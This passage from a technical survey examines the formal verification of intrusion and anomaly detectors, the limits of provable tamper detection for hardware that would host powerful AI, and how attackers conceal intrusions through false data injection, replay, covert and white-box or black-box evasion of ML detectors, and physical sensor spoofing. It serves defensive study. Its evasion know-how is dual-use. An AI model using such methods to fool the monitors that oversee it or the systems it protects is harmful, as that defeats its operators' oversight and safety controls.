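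A score can fall slightly and still be above the alarm threshold, so the 877 counterexamples are not necessarily missed fires. The 212 counterexamples to the blur property are more serious, because in each one the detector scores a fire below the threshold even though the fire is bright enough that the detector is expected to find it.

Blur matters because a distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its light over 5 × 5 pixels. The blur pattern differs slightly between sensors of the same model. The manufacturer's formula for the pattern contains operations that the verifier doesn't support, so the team trained a small network to approximate the formula. The proofs therefore apply only to this approximation. The network's errors on validation data were smaller than the sensor's noise, but the team leaves verifying the network to future work.

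The blur property has four free parameters instead of one, and 62% of its queries reached the four-hour limit. The paper gives an average solving time of 2,188 seconds, but it counts each timeout as zero seconds. If every timed-out query ran for the full four hours, the queries took about 6,200 GPU-hours in total. The paper also reports both 1,698 and 2,011 as the number of images, but only 2,011 matches the results.

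The satellite networks are tiny, but their input is a histogram that other software computes from the sensor readings. This software estimates the friction from the wheel's speed and torque, finds the moments when the friction changes, and sorts the changes by size. Longuet and colleagues could not verify this software, so they approximated its effect. They added noise to a recording ten times, computed the ten histograms, and noted the lowest and highest value in each bin. Marabou then checked every histogram within those limits.

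The noise can produce histograms outside these limits, and the limits also include histograms it would never produce. An eleventh noisy copy has up to a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the limits in any given bin, by the counting argument behind conformal prediction. The team reports that using more than ten copies changed the limits little. The proof is exact for the network, but its link to the noisy sensor is still only an estimate.

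Changing the signal's amplitude by more than 2% often changed the class, though mostly from one level of urgency to another. The networks were much more robust when the team tested only whether they detected the fault. The team also looked for conditions that guarantee a particular class for every histogram that meets them. They found such conditions for three of the four outputs of one network, but none for the other.

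The elevator classifier distinguishes three kinds of fault and has no output for a healthy elevator. The paper reports one answer for each network and each ε, so each proof appears to cover only the inputs within ε of a single journey out of 2,517. The team also tested networks that estimate how severe a fault is, but proved nothing about them. The paper treats the failed proofs as counterexamples, but the tool used approximate bounds, so the proofs may have failed only because the bounds were too loose.

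### Certificates for individual flows

*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomised smoothing to network traffic before anyone had verified global rules for an intrusion detector. Standard smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature, which makes sense for pixels but less so for traffic, where one feature may be a duration and another a packet count. BARS learns how much noise each feature can tolerate, and so gives each feature its own certified range.

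The team tested BARS on three published detectors, including Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of many small autoencoders. On 1,000 samples from a Mirai botnet data set, BARS certified an average radius of 0.42 for Kitsune in 20 seconds. The complete verifier β-CROWN certified 0.29 in 2.8 hours, partly because the team had to run it 100 times with different distances. The two numbers don't measure exactly the same thing, because BARS certifies the vote over noisy copies of each sample, while β-CROWN certifies the original network. The BARS radius is also an average over features, so a large radius for one feature can hide a small radius for another.

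Wang and colleagues object that a global property does not show how close a particular flow is to the decision boundary, and that it gives no warning about live traffic because the owner verifies it before deployment. Both objections are fair, but Flood and colleagues found a weakness in BARS when they applied it to their own verified detector. BARS gave certified ranges well above 1 for features that can only lie between 0 and 1. Most of the noise had pushed features below 0, and the software then reset them to 0, so the noise tested almost nothing. Flood and colleagues add that BARS works as intended in more general settings.

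Later researchers try to certify detectors against the changes an attacker can make. *CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, certifies against padded packets, delays and inserted dummy packets together, and reports much stronger guarantees than earlier methods across six models and two data sets. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) adds noise only to features that an attacker sets directly, such as the sizes of outgoing packets. Li's detectors are language models with about 8 billion parameters that read the features of a flow as text.

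Without special training, these models gave weak certificates. After training on noisy copies of the training data, they reached 55% to 100% certified accuracy on two data sets, against an attacker who can change each controllable feature by 0.05 of its range. On a third data set, the standard version of this training failed, but using more noisy copies raised certified accuracy to 76% for one model and 69% for the other.

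Larger changes are harder to certify. A certificate against a change of ε in each of 14 features needs a radius of ε√14, which is 0.19 for ε = 0.05 and 0.56 for ε = 0.15. Li uses 200 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence. At the lowest noise level (σ = 0.25), these settings limit the radius to 0.46 even if all 200 votes agree, so no flow could get a certificate for ε = 0.15, however stable the detector was. More noise or more copies would raise the limit.

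The certificate also assumes that all other features stay the same. In one data set, these include the average delay between packets in both directions, which an attacker can influence but not set exactly. An attacker who sends packets more slowly would change that average and move the input outside the certified set.

### How the proofs depend on simple designs

All the verified networks are small, except those in the smoothing results. The verified flood detector still did better than LUCID on new data, and the elevator classifiers were 89% to 97% accurate. But Refaeli and colleagues note that industrial models are often larger than theirs, and even at this size their blur property was too hard to verify for most images.

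The inputs are simplified too. Flood and colleagues left out statistics such as average packet size because they depend on one another and are awkward to describe in a rule. The satellite networks receive a short histogram instead of the full recording. These simplifications make the proofs possible, but the proofs don't cover every step from event to alarm.

The properties were also chosen partly for convenience. Attackers use more than the four packet-direction patterns chosen, for example. How the properties were chosen also affects how to interpret the success rates. The network team revised its rules and retrained its detector until the proofs succeeded, so every final rule was bound to hold. The wildfire team kept its property unchanged and reported every image on which the detector failed. Its 56% success rate is therefore not evidence of a worse detector, and may be the more informative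 result.

### Putting counterexamples to use

When a proof fails, Refaeli and colleagues trace each counterexample to the background texture or fire pattern that caused it, then add similar examples to the training data. Timeouts are less useful, because they mainly show that the team needs to adjust the verifier or narrow the question.

In another experiment, Flood and colleagues used a verifier to find which changes to an attack could most easily fool a detector. They trained an ordinary network to detect SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, and it reached an F1 of 0.81. The verifier could increase only the features that an attacker controls, within limits that the researchers widened step by step. Adding delays was by far the most effective change. Padding the packets worked only with much larger changes, and altering the flags alone never worked. The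 ranking gives the owner a specific weakness to fix, but it applies only to this network, and the search took about 12 hours per flow on a laptop.

Counterexamples can also help while a detector is running. *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2024) describes Iceman, which protects detectors made of many decision trees. Each tree divides the possible inputs into boxes, so a verifier can find whole regions where a small change to a known example alters the decision. A verifier normally stops at the first such region, but the team modified one to collect them all. This took 33 to 155 minutes for each of four data sets, two of them from cars' internal networks. Iceman then flags new inputs that resemble those in the regions as likely attempts at evasion.

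In tests where half the inputs had been deliberately altered, Iceman classified at least 98% correctly, but this accuracy was measured rather than proved. The verifier's regions are exact, but Iceman stores them as separate ranges for each feature and scores an input by how many important features fall within their ranges. The altered inputs came from two verification tools, one of which had also produced the regions, so a different method of evasion might succeed more often. The team also observed that training tree ensembles on altered examples made the ensembles easier to evade. Adding counterexamples to the training data, which worked well for the neural network, may therefore not suit every kind of detector.

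A counterexample is most useful if somebody could produce it in practice, but a verifier returns a list of feature values, and there may be no sequence of packets with those values. In later work, Flood used specifications to generate altered examples that correspond to real traffic, and in some cases these examples improved on standard attacks.

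## Whether a proof about readings reaches the physical world

The proofs described so far are about readings, but an owner wants a guarantee about intrusions. These are different claims:

for every reading x in the set D, the detector raises an alarm

for every intrusion e and every condition c, the detector raises an alarm

A verifier can prove the claim about readings from the network's weights alone. To prove the claim about intrusions, the owner also needs a definition of intrusion and a sensor model. The sensor model is a function M(e, c) that gives the reading for each event e and condition c, where c is anything else that affects the reading, such as temperature or noise. Let D be the set of readings that the claim about readings covers. If M(e, c) is in D for every intrusion e and every condition c, the claim about intrusions follows from the claim about readings.

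In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for AI systems in general. Without a model of the world, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not how those outputs affect the world.

### A proof about thefts of water

A complete proof is possible for a simple system. Suppose a water tank has a base of 10 square metres, and a thief may draw water through a pipe that has no meter. Water doesn't vanish, so over an hour

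change in level = (inflow − outflow through the meters − stolen volume) / 10 m²

The detector calculates the change in level it expects from the meters and compares it with the change on the level gauge. Suppose each gauge reading is within 1 cm of the true level, and the metered net flow is within 0.1 cubic metres of the true flow, which is equivalent to 1 cm of level. The gauge is read at the start and end of the hour, so its readings contribute up to 2 cm of error and the meters up to 1 cm. Without a theft, the difference between the two changes (the residual) is at most 3 cm, so a threshold of 3 cm never gives a false alarm.

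A theft of V cubic metres lowers the level by 10V cm, and measurement errors can offset at most 3 cm of that drop. The residual exceeds the threshold whenever 10V is more than 6, so the detector raises an alarm for every theft of more than 600 litres within one of its hourly checks.

This proof is about thefts, but it assumes that the tank has the stated size and no leaks, that the instruments are as accurate as stated, and that nobody has altered their readings. Someone has to establish these assumptions by measurement and inspection. The proof also does not cover a thief who takes 500 litres every hour.

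### What counts as an intrusion

An intrusion into a server case is harder to define, because the most natural definition, "an unauthorised person interferes with the case", works poorly in several ordinary situations.

A technician may open the case exactly as an intruder would, and a radio probe can't measure whether the person has permission. The owner can give the detector another input, such as a digitally signed maintenance order, but then the guarantee depends on nobody stealing the technician's credentials. Or the owner can define an intrusion as any opening of the case. The alarm is then correct even when a technician sets it off, and someone has to decide whether to act on it.

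An earthquake may shift the cables enough to change the radio fingerprint. The resulting alarm is false under the first definition, because no person interfered, but correct if the definition is "the contents have moved since installation". An owner who wants no alarm during earthquakes has to specify which movements count as an earthquake, and an intruder who can shake the case in the same way will not trigger an alarm either.

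A sensor frozen at a normal value is a fault rather than an intrusion, and it does no harm until somebody breaks in. Its reading then stays normal whatever the intruder does. The owner must either assume that the sensor works or require an alarm when it freezes. In the water tank, the detector detects a frozen gauge only if the meters show that the level should have changed by more than 3 cm.

An intruder may also have a smaller effect than thermal drift. Suppose drift alone can put a reading anywhere between −1 and 1, and the intruder adds 0.5. A detector that never gives a false alarm has to stay silent for every reading up to 1, so it misses the intruder whenever the drift is 0.5 or less. If all drift values are equally likely, this happens 75% of the time. A detector can avoid both misses and false alarms only if the intruder's effect is larger than 2, the full width of the drift range.

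A workable definition of an intrusion needs a minimum size and a list of conditions. For example, an intrusion might be any metal object at least 0.3 mm thick that enters the case by at least 40 mm while the temperature is within a stated range and the sensors work. Somebody then has to show that every such object, at every position, changes the reading enough to trigger an alarm. An intruder may try to break one of the conditions, perhaps by heating the room, so the detector should also raise an alarm when it can detect that a condition has failed.

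### Different events with the same reading

If an intrusion and a harmless event produce the same reading, a detector that uses only that reading can't tell them apart, so better training or a stronger verifier won't help. In the water tank, for example, an intruder who pours in as much water as they take out leaves the level where it would have been.

With noise and drift, two events usually produce overlapping ranges of readings rather than one identical reading. There is still a limit that applies to every detector:

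miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance. For any set of readings, the intrusion and the harmless event each have some probability of producing a reading in that set, and TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities over all sets. The readings that raise an alarm are one of these sets, so the two error rates must add up to at least 1 − TV. In the drift example TV is 0.25, so they add up to at least 75% wherever the owner sets the threshold.

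A verifier would not reveal the problem, because it could correctly prove that the detector stays silent for every reading between −1 and 0.9 even though many of those readings come from intrusions. The owner needs a measurement that differs between the two events. A thermometer could help predict the drift, which would narrow the range the detector has to tolerate. Comparing readings taken a second apart could also help, because drift is slow, but an intruder who works slowly enough would still look like drift.

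### Models of sensors

In the tank, the sensor model follows from the conservation of water. To get one for a radio inside a server case, the owner would have to calculate how an object at any position changes the echoes. Staat and colleagues argued that such calculations are impractical and counted this as protection against attackers, but it also leaves the owner without a sensor model to use in a proof.

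Cameras present a similar problem, and much of the recent work on sensor models concerns them. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2022) points out that perception may be impossible to specify formally, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. It proposes specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues adopt. A rule that a car must not hit anything is precise even if no one can define the correct output of its camera software. For a tamper detector, the rule might be that the secret keys are gone before an intruder can read them. The verifier then doesn't have to define which readings show tampering, but does need a model of everything between the event and the outcome, including the sensor.

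The model can be exact if the rules that produce an image are known. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes a method that splits a scene into objects, moves each one and reassembles the picture, with guaranteed bounds on every pixel. Its tests used simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where a program draws the scene.

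A real camera has no such exact formula, so researchers train a neural network to imitate it. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a car that must brake before it reaches an obstacle. Their network generates the image that the camera would produce, given the car's state and physical conditions such as lighting. Some earlier networks used random numbers with no physical meaning in place of those conditions. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), a verifier then has to consider far more images than the system would ever produce.

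Akinwande and colleagues divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found a failure to stop in time in each of 3,498 others. The remaining 1,825 are unresolved, nearly all because the team has not yet analysed them. On a greyscale version with an older imitation of the camera, they resolved every cell, whereas the best previous method had left 38% unresolved. This is progress in verifying a camera, a neural network and a moving vehicle together.

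The guarantee holds only for the imitation camera, and the team acknowledges that nothing formally links it to a real one. The training and test images came from a driving simulator. On colour images not used in training, the typical pixel error was at least 6% of the brightness range. The team could in principle allow for such errors by proving the property for every image within that distance of the imitation camera's output. But α,β-CROWN left many properties of small image networks unsettled even when each pixel could change by only 0.4%.

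Another approach is to check the model against new data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a conservative model of perception from recorded runs, derives a safety guarantee from it, and tests whether the guarantee holds in a new environment. The test can expose a model that is wrong about ordinary conditions, but it is less useful against intruders because the recordings may contain nothing like what an intruder will do.

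### The case for provable tamper detection

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want proofs that cover the physical world. They argue that people can safely control very powerful AI only if the hardware it runs on provably obeys stated rules. An attacker who opened that hardware unnoticed could change the rules, so they call for proofs that a device will detect "every physically possible attack". The device might measure temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, and follow a precise rule for when to warn other devices and when to erase secrets. They present such proofs as an open research problem. Their case rests on several premises, most of which critics have objected to.

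Tegmark and Omohundro hold that mathematics can describe physical systems precisely enough to prove what they will do. They accept that such descriptions are approximations and call bounding the errors a key challenge. Critics object that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the symbols match it. For example, when NASA engineers formally checked the design of a landing computer for the Perseverance rover, they proved that its logic was correct, but not that no transistor would fail or that the rover would land safely.

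A prediction depends on the starting conditions as well as the laws of physics, so even perfect laws would not be enough. In the server case, the starting conditions include the position of every cable. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this in a footnote and propose to infer the starting conditions from data, allowing cautiously for uncertainty. Critics reply that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system.

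Proving a narrow property may require very little of this information. The tank proof uses the area of the base and a few error limits, but doesn't model how the water swirls. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* makes this argument for driving. Engineers would prove that a car obeys certain rules if its sensors work, and separately measure how often the sensors fail. The rules define safety as not causing an accident, so the proof doesn't require predicting what every other driver will do.

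The argument is convincing for accidents, but this definition of safety doesn't suit an intrusion detector, whose guarantee has to cover malicious interference. The essay points out that we don't blame a driver when someone has maliciously removed a stop sign, and it leaves such interference outside the guarantee.

**Devices can be designed for proof.** Omohundro replies to critics that engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify, even if verifying an arbitrary machine may be hopeless. He and Tegmark expect the final software to be ordinary code rather than a neural network, with AI helping to discover the algorithm and the proof. The tank detector, for example, is only a subtraction and a threshold, which makes a proof much easier. AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023, but that doesn't make gauges more accurate.

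Critics also ask how an owner would know that a device matches the one described in the proof. A factory may have made a mistake, or someone may have added a hidden circuit. Checking every transistor could mean taking the device apart, and giving inspectors the full design creates its own security risks. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise the problem and cite an attack in which a hidden capacitor on a chip slowly charges whenever a rare instruction runs, and eventually opens a back door. They propose protected factories, records of where each part has been, and hardware that is easier to inspect. These could make a substitution much harder, but the owner would have to trust the factory, the records and the inspection equipment.

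Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. One method is to access some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change value, which cannot happen in the models that software proofs usually rely on.

Cryptographers prove that a scheme is secure against an attacker with stated abilities, such as a limit on computing power. Tegmark and Omohundro want to do the same for physical attacks. In the tank example, the specified attacker can remove water through an unmetered pipe but can't alter the gauge, so the proof gives no assurance against someone who can do both.

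They also argue that proof is essential, because a safety property with no proof must have some way to violate it. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. So if a property has no proof, some allowed situation violates it. But the axioms may allow situations that never occur. If nobody has established how accurate the gauge is, the axioms allow it to be wrong by a metre, and the alarm can't be proved correct even if the real gauge is accurate to a centimetre. The lack of a proof is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that an attack is possible.

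Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers can specify sensors so that tampering is guaranteed to be detected and to erase the private keys. This guarantee requires that every act of tampering produce a reading in D, that every reading in D raise an alarm, and that the alarm erase the keys before the intruder can copy them or cut the power. A verifier for neural networks can check only the second requirement.

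Tegmark and Omohundro more accurately describe this as an unsolved problem. Dalrymple and colleagues list it among "low-hanging fruit" that needs no complex specification or model of the world, which seems too optimistic. It is easy to write "tampering erases the keys" but hard to define tampering, as the examples of the technician, the earthquake and the small needle show. Tegmark and Omohundro also warn that attackers could trigger the erasure on purpose.

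### How much a conditional guarantee is worth

The more careful advocates agree with the critics that any proof about a physical device depends on assumptions, so much of this dispute is about emphasis. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They also point to bridge engineering, where theory has helped despite imperfect measurements. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

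The remaining disagreement is about how much such a guarantee is worth when its assumptions come from measurement. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

For a detector that checks once a second, an ε of one in a million gives a guarantee of about 92% for a day but almost none for a year. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be about 3 in 10 billion. By the zero-failure rule, showing that ε is this small through observation alone would take around 300 years without a single error in the model. The formula is often too pessimistic, since a model that has been right for an hour will probably be right for the next second. Still, the example shows that a proof can move the problem of very rare failures from the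 detector to the proof's assumptions without removing it.

Bensalem and colleagues prefer statistical guarantees because they consider absolute ones infeasible in such an uncertain environment. Tegmark and Omohundro would object that an adversary can manipulate evidence, and that only mathematical proof deserves complete trust. That is a good argument against relying on test results alone, but it applies equally to the measurements their own proofs rely on, since an attacker can look for the temperature at which a gauge is least accurate.

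A conditional guarantee is most valuable when its assumptions are few, easy to check and hard for an intruder to influence. The size of a concrete tank is easy to check and hard to influence, unlike the accuracy of readings from a gauge on an unprotected network. With a proof, the owner at least knows that an intruder of the specified kind can escape detection only if one of the listed assumptions is false. The owner, who might not otherwise know what the alarm depends on, can then spend money on protecting the weakest assumption.

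Monitors can also check some assumptions while the detector runs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose such monitors for self-driving cars, which would switch to a safer mode when conditions no longer match the model. In a server case, a thermometer could raise an alarm when the temperature leaves the range that the proof covers. The guarantee would then also depend on the thermometer, which an intruder might tamper with first.

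## How an attacker hides an intrusion

In a concealment attack, an attacker changes sensor readings to make an intrusion look normal to the detector. Whether this works depends on what the attacker knows about the detector and how many of its inputs the attacker can change.

### What the attacker knows and can change

A white-box attacker knows the detector's model, fitted weights and threshold, so they can test forged readings on a private copy before sending any. An attacker without that knowledge might send readings to the real detector and learn from its outputs. Erba and colleagues consider this unrealistic in an industrial plant, because a failed attempt could raise the alarm. Their black-box attacker never queries the detector and knows only that it uses deep learning. The attacker's only data are recordings of normal readings, collected by eavesdropping on the plant's network.

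Attackers also differ in how much access they have. An attacker who takes over a plant's central computer can change every reading, while one who takes over a single pumping station can change only the readings that pass through it. Some attackers can read all the traffic on the network but alter only a small part of it. Others change the physical scene or interfere with a sensor without touching the network.

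An attacker who knows a lot about the detector doesn't always have much access to the system. A former employee may know the detector in detail but be able to reach only one gauge, while someone who has broken into the control room may be able to change everything without knowing how the detector works.

### False data that leaves no residual

Many detectors raise an alarm when sensors disagree with one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can change several readings consistently, so that no disagreement appears. They describe the readings with a linear model:

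z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the state (the quantities the operators want to know), and e is noise. The matrix H gives what each sensor should read for any state. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then calculates the residual z − Hx̂. It suspects bad data if the length of the residual exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the attacker picks any error c and adds a = Hc to the readings. These are exactly the changes that the sensors would show if the state had really moved by c, so the best-fitting estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is

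(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is unchanged, so readings that passed the check still pass. The estimate is now wrong by c, which the attacker can make as large as they like.

As a simple example, consider three gauges that measure the water level in the same tank. H is a column of three 1s, and the best estimate of the level is the average reading. Suppose all three gauges read 10, and the alarm threshold for the length of the residual is 1.

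- If the attacker raises all three readings to 13, the estimate is 13 and every residual is 0.
- If the attacker raises only one reading to 13, the estimate is 11 and the residuals are 2, −1 and −1. Their length is √6, or about 2.4, so the detector raises an alarm.
- If the attacker raises two readings to 13, the estimate is 12 and the residuals are 1, 1 and −2. The detector raises an alarm, but the honest gauge has the largest residual. Some older methods discard the reading with the largest residual, which would leave only the two false ones.

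Liu and colleagues also describe attacks that exploit the error the detector tolerates. In this example, an attacker who controls one gauge can raise its reading by about 1.2 without exceeding the threshold, which moves the estimate by 0.4.

With m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than m − n of the meters can always construct an undetected attack. The attack must leave the other meters unchanged, and each of them adds one equation that c has to satisfy. There are fewer than n of these equations and c has n numbers, so a nonzero solution exists. For the three gauges, m − n is 2, so the attacker needs all three.

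In a large power grid, the attacker may need to control only a small share of the meters, because each unknown quantity affects only the meters near it. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount using 10 meters.

In practice, the attacker has to know H, which depends on how the grid is connected at that moment. Maintenance and breakdowns often change these connections, and normally only the control centre knows the current layout. Many of the meters are inside guarded substations. The linear model is only an approximation, and it gets worse for large grids. An experienced operator might also notice that something is wrong.

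### Checking how readings change over time

The three-gauge detector compares readings taken at the same moment. It would not react if someone drained the tank, because all three gauges would fall together. A detector with a model of how the level changes could detect the theft. It would also detect a jump in all three readings from 10 to 13 within a second while the inlet pump was off.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out how much such a model helps. They considered linear systems and an attacker who knows the system's equations and its exact state at all times and has unlimited computing power. They compared three kinds of monitor. A static monitor checks readings only against others taken at the same time. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the system changes over time. An active monitor does what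 a dynamic monitor does and can also inject test signals.

A static monitor provably can't detect an attack that changes only the physical process, such as draining a tank. Dynamic monitors are much harder to evade. An attack escapes every dynamic monitor only if the resulting readings match those the system could have produced from some starting state without an attack. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) adds that a dynamic monitor may need fewer measurements than a static one.

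Some systems allow undetectable attacks. Suppose a plant has two tanks and its only sensor measures their combined weight. An attacker who pumps water from one tank to the other changes both levels but not the reading, so no detector that uses only that sensor can reveal the transfer. Pasqualetti and colleagues combined physical changes with false readings to design an undetectable theft of water from a reservoir in a simulated city water network.

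Active monitors, which inject a test signal, can't detect any more of these attacks than dynamic ones. In a linear system, the response to the test signal adds to the effect of the attack. An attack that is invisible without the signal therefore stays invisible with it, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal. Test signals can still expose weaker attackers, including those who replay old readings.

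### Replayed readings

In a replay attack, the attacker records readings during normal operation and sends them again during the intrusion. The attacker needs no model of the plant and no knowledge of the detector. If the attacker replaces every reading, the detector receives only data recorded during normal operation.

The replay has to match everything the attacker can't replace. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) gives the example of a security camera in a public place. A recording from a sunny afternoon would look wrong if other sensors showed that it was raining or dark. The readings may also jump from their true values to the recorded ones when the replay starts, which can reveal the attack.

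In a covert attack, the attacker calculates how the attack changes the sensor readings and subtracts that effect from the current readings. For example, if the attack lowers the level in a tank by 2 cm a minute, the attacker adds 2 cm to the reported level for each minute of the attack. The forged readings still show ordinary variations and the effects of the operators' commands, but the calculation requires a good model of the plant.

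### Hiding from reconstruction-based detectors

Erba and colleagues tested replay and two more elaborate attacks on the autoencoder described earlier, which raises an alarm when its average squared residual is too high.

The white-box attack starts with the sensor with the largest residual, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, and keeps changes that reduce the error. It continues until the score falls below the threshold or the attacker runs out of attempts. For the black-box attack, the researchers trained their own autoencoder on eavesdropped normal readings. Given readings from an attack, the autoencoder outputs similar ones that fit the normal patterns, and the attacker sends those to the detector instead.

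The team used a simulated water network with 43 sensors and recordings from 82 sensors at the Singapore test plant. The table shows the share of attack readings that the detector flagged.

| Attack and access | Simulated network | Test plant |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Replay, all sensors | 0% | 7% |
| White-box, all sensors | 14% | 7% |
| Black-box, all sensors | 14% | 31% |
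| Replay, one controller's sensors | 36% | 64% |
| White-box, one controller's sensors | 34% | 12% |
| Black-box, changes one controller's sensors but reads all | 34% | 36% |
| Black-box, changes and reads only one controller's sensors | 39% | 45% |

When the attacker had access to every sensor, simple replay worked at least as well as the other attacks. With only limited access to the test plant, an attacker did far better with the white-box attack than with replay. Erba and colleagues report that changing 4 of the 82 sensors reduced detection from 68% to 12%. A few sensors are enough because the score averages the residuals, so correcting the largest ones removes most of it.

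Whether replay hides an intrusion depends on which sensors the attacker controls as well as how many. The paper says that replay fails when the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors, because the replayed readings no longer match the others. In one experiment on the simulated network, replaying only some of the sensors did increase detection until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43. But the paper's claim is too general, since replaying one controller's sensors on the same network reduced detection from 60% to 36%.

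The black-box attacker needed only 16 hours of normal readings from the test plant to reduce detection to 24%. With the full recording, the attack reduced it only to 31%. On the simulated network, the same attack also hid anomalies from two other kinds of neural network that the researchers had not designed it to fool.

The team then tried the attacks in real time at the plant. They manipulated its equipment in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes each. The detector noticed four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when either the white-box or the black-box attack hid them. The black-box method took about 5 milliseconds to forge each set of readings, which is fast enough for a live attack because the plant recorded a set only every 10 seconds. The researchers assumed an attacker who could change all the readings and simulated that step instead of breaking into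 the network, so the trial does not show how easily an outsider could gain the necessary access.

Zizzo and colleagues found a similar weakness in a network that predicts a water-treatment plant's next readings. They hid real attacks from it by changing an average of 2.87 of its 12 sensors, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026).

### Constant readings and other simple forgeries

Erba and Tippenhauer tested whether detectors that don't use deep learning are harder to fool. They chose four designs from leading security conferences and tried three simple forgeries: a constant value equal to the sensor's average, random noise with the sensor's usual average and spread, and replayed past readings. None of these requires knowing the plant's physics.

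| What the detector checks | Flagged without concealment | Constant readings | Replay of all its sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern of one tank level over time | 63% | 6% | 7% |
| Rules that link sensors, pumps and valves | 47% | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| One pressure, predicted from its past values | 28% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Three sensors together, at two moments | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Three of the four detectors did not treat a water level that had stopped moving as suspicious, though a person looking at a screen would quickly notice it. The rule-based detector, for example, missed it because its rules apply when something happens, such as a rule that a level should rise after a pump starts. If all the readings stay constant, nothing appears to happen, so no rule is broken. Forging only 4 of the 43 readings reduced this detector's detection rate to 1.4%.

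The detector that resisted constant readings compares three sensors with one another and with their own values 100 time steps later. To find out why it was more robust, Erba and Tippenhauer removed parts of it and retrained it. Without the later values, it missed every attack hidden behind constant readings set to each sensor's median. With only one sensor, it missed every attack hidden by any of the three forgeries. A version trained only on normal data was as robust as the original, which had also been trained on attacks. The protection therefore came from combining comparisons between sensors with comparisons over time.

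Replaying all three sensors still defeated the detector, as expected. When the attacker could replay only two, the detector flagged 77% of the attack readings.

The researchers had to rewrite two of the four detectors because the original code was not available. They could not reproduce the rule-based detector's published results on two data sets, so they tested it on a third. The original version of this detector may have been stronger. But its failure with constant readings follows from how the rules work, so it probably does not depend on small differences in the code.

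### Attacks published in 2026

Recent attacks use methods other than false values. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that changes when network observations reach the detector but not their contents. For example, a delay could make a detector compare a new tank level with an old pump setting. A signature that covers only the values would not reveal the delay.

*Baiting AI* (2026) trains a program to attack an industrial plant while avoiding detection. The program learns to choose actions that look like normal variation, at moments when the detector is least likely to flag them. In the paper's experiments, the program evaded detectors based on machine learning.

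A detector's accuracy on ordinary tests is a poor predictor of its accuracy against such attackers. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared three classifiers of network traffic. The most accurate, a random forest, classified 99.98% of ordinary traffic correctly, but its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points when the researchers changed each feature by 0.01 of its standard deviation. A neural network kept 95.5% accuracy under the same change.

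An attacker might be unable to produce real traffic that matches these altered features. The features also include a timestamp and an identifier for each connection. The forest may have relied on these accidental clues, which could explain both its near-perfect score and its collapse. The results show how misleading an ordinary accuracy score can be, but they therefore don't establish that random forests are always fragile.

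Defenders have made progress against well-informed attackers when some sensors are secure. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) assumes the attacker knows the plant's equations, its controller and the alarm threshold, and keeps every change within the detector's tolerance. The defence exposes the deception by using sensors that the attacker can't alter.

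Whether a detector counts as robust depends heavily on the attacker its testers assume. Erba and Tippenhauer note that two vehicle studies reached different conclusions about the same detection method because they assumed different attackers. An owner therefore needs to know which sensors the testers let the attacker change and what they assumed the attacker knew.

### Signals that deceive the sensor itself

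Encryption and digital signatures can prevent an attacker from forging readings on the network. A signature shows that a particular sensor sent a number and that nobody has changed it since, but the number may still be false, because the sensor signs whatever its electronics measure.

A sensor converts a physical quantity into a voltage and then into a number. Anything else that produces the same voltage gives the same number. Many accelerometers measure the movement of a tiny weight on springs, and a loud sound can shake that weight. Light can produce a signal in a microphone, and a long wire can pick up radio waves like an antenna.

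Researchers have used radio waves, sound and light to make sensors produce false signals. In 2013, Foo Kune and colleagues used radio interference to create false signals in heart devices and microphones. In 2017, Trippel and colleagues used sound to make accelerometers report movements that had not happened. In 2020, Sugawara and colleagues used a laser to make voice assistants respond to commands that nobody had spoken.

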